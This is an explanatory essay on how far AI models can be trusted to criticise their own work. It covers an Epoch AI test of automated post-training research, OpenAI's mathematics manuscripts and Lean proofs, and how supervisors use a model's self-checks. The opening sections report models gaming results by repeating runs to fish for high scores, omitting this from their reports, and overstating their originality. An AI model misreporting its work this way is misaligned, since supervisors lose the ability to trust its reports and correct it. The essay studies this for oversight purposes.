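*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test that showed what can happen when a model recognises a flaw and has a reason not to report it. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI then compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

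Both models reported better results than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. For example, if random variation in a score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing.

Fable and Sol both recognised this in their reasoning. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). But its report mentioned the runs only in passing, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also presented their methods as more original than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, probably knew the human method from its training data. It based its own method on part of the human one and didn't say so.

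So Fable could detect the flaw and state it in a few words that a person could easily have checked, but it left those words out of its report. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or merely inconsistent, but the effect on a supervisor who read only the reports would have been the same.

The case is limited evidence about self-critique because it involves few models and a single research task, which was to develop a method, not to criticise one. If someone had asked the models directly which of their results were least likely to hold up, they might have mentioned the repeated runs. Asking in a new conversation would make the model less lenient towards its own work, as Khullar and colleagues found, but a critic that saw only the finished report could not know how many runs there had been, so it would also need the experiment logs.

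### 722 manuscripts and what a person still has to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

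Self-critique should be most useful for honest mistakes such as a sign error, which is easy to confirm once someone has pointed to the line but hard to find in hundreds of papers. If one mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript, the whole set would take about 14 years. The three withdrawals do not give an error rate, since they include only errors that came to light within a day. They also do not show how well the model can criticise its own proofs.

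About 45% of the papers, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Formal proof is the best case for the premise that checking can be made easier for people, because the reader no longer has to look for mistakes in the argument. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that the reader still has to check that the code proves what the paper claims.

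The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the model could prove it and appear to have solved a much harder problem.

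Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some of the code covers intermediate results. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. An expert can usually spot such a difference quickly, but some formal statements take a lot of work to read. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

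For the papers without Lean code, people have to read the argument itself, with or without a model's critique to guide them.

### Five uses and what they demand

Whether self-critique is good enough depends on how people use the model's verdict. Suppose a model writes 10,000 changes to a program, and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. When it checks its work, it flags 80 of the flawed changes (h = 80%) and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones (f = 5%). The table lists five uses of this checker, from the least demanding to the most.

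| Use | What matters most | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | Errors repaired compared with errors introduced | Up to 80 flaws to repair and 495 sound changes at risk |
| Choosing what people review | Detection rate among the items they have time to read | 575 flagged changes, with 80 of the 100 flaws |
| Critique shown to a person | Share of complaints that are false | 86% of complaints |
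| Training signal | Misses and false alarms that follow a pattern | Full reward for 20 flawed changes, none for 495 sound ones |
| Sole approval | Share of serious flaws missed (1 − h) | 20 flaws in 9,425 approved changes |

Self-critique can serve as a drafting aid. The model revises its work first, and people then review it as thoroughly as they would have anyway. If the model repairs half of the flagged flaws, it removes 40, so revision helps as long as it introduces serious flaws into fewer than 40 of the 495 sound changes, or about 8%. Supervisors can measure the repair rate and the rate of new flaws on a sample. The model's willingness to report flaws matters little, because people do not rely on its verdict.

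Self-critique can help people choose what to review. The 575 flagged changes contain 80 of the flaws, whereas 575 changes picked at random would contain about six. A checker that is much too unreliable to approve anything can therefore still save reviewers a lot of time. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a problem when the answers with the highest-scoring critiques came first.

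The risk is in the changes that the model does not flag. If nobody reads them, self-critique is the only approval for 94% of the work. Reviewers can read a random sample, but it has to be large, because they would expect to find only about one flaw in 500 unflagged changes, and about a third of the time they would find none.

When a person reviews a model's critique, the outcome depends on how well they can reject false complaints. In the example, six out of seven complaints are false, although the false-alarm rate is only 5%. If reviewers accept 90% of the true complaints and 10% of the false ones, they will act on 72 real flaws and about 50 imaginary ones. They can do better if each complaint names a particular line and explains how it fails, as in the "/safedir" case. A complaint that the code is "not robust" would be much harder to reject.

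Reviewers may also pay less attention to whatever the critique doesn't mention. In the experiments with summaries and code, people found more flaws with critiques than without, so any such effect was smaller than the benefit. A supervisor can test for this inattention by including some work with known flaws that the critique missed.

When a critic's verdicts are used as a training signal, they determine which behaviour the developers reward. Random mistakes do limited damage because training still favours sound changes. In the example, a sound change is rewarded 95% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. Systematic mistakes are much worse. If the 20 missed flaws are all the same kind of security hole, the model gets full reward each time it leaves that hole, and may do so more often. The critic's detection rate, measured before training, would then overstate how well it detects flaws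 in the model's later work.

Such training can also discourage a model from reporting flaws in its work, because it earns a reward for approving that work. DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment avoids this only when the separate verifier is right. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, but did not test this by training a model on the assisted reviews. They acknowledged that critics might introduce their own consistent biases.

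Under sole approval, work goes into use if the model approves it, without a person looking at it first. In the example, the share of changes with a serious flaw falls from 1% to 0.2%. That may be good enough for work that is easy to undo, but not if one flaw could cause a disaster. The model would need to detect 99% of flaws to let through only one on average.

Proving that a checker misses fewer than 1% of flaws is hard. A checker that misses 1% will still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time, so to pass a convincing test, it would have to catch roughly 300 known flaws without a miss. If one change in 100 is flawed, people would have to review about 30,000 changes thoroughly to find that many. Inserting flaws takes much less work, but McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from natural ones, and in tests by Phan and colleagues, models corrected inserted mistakes far more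 often than their own.

Even a large test can fail to reveal that a model isn't reporting flaws it has a reason to leave out. Suppose a test contains 100 flaws, including five of this kind, and the model flags none of the five but catches 80% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 76%, close enough to 80% that supervisors could overlook the pattern. Checking again with the same model would not help. To catch these flaws, supervisors need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own reports, such as complete experiment logs, tests written by someone else or a formal proof whose statement a person has read.
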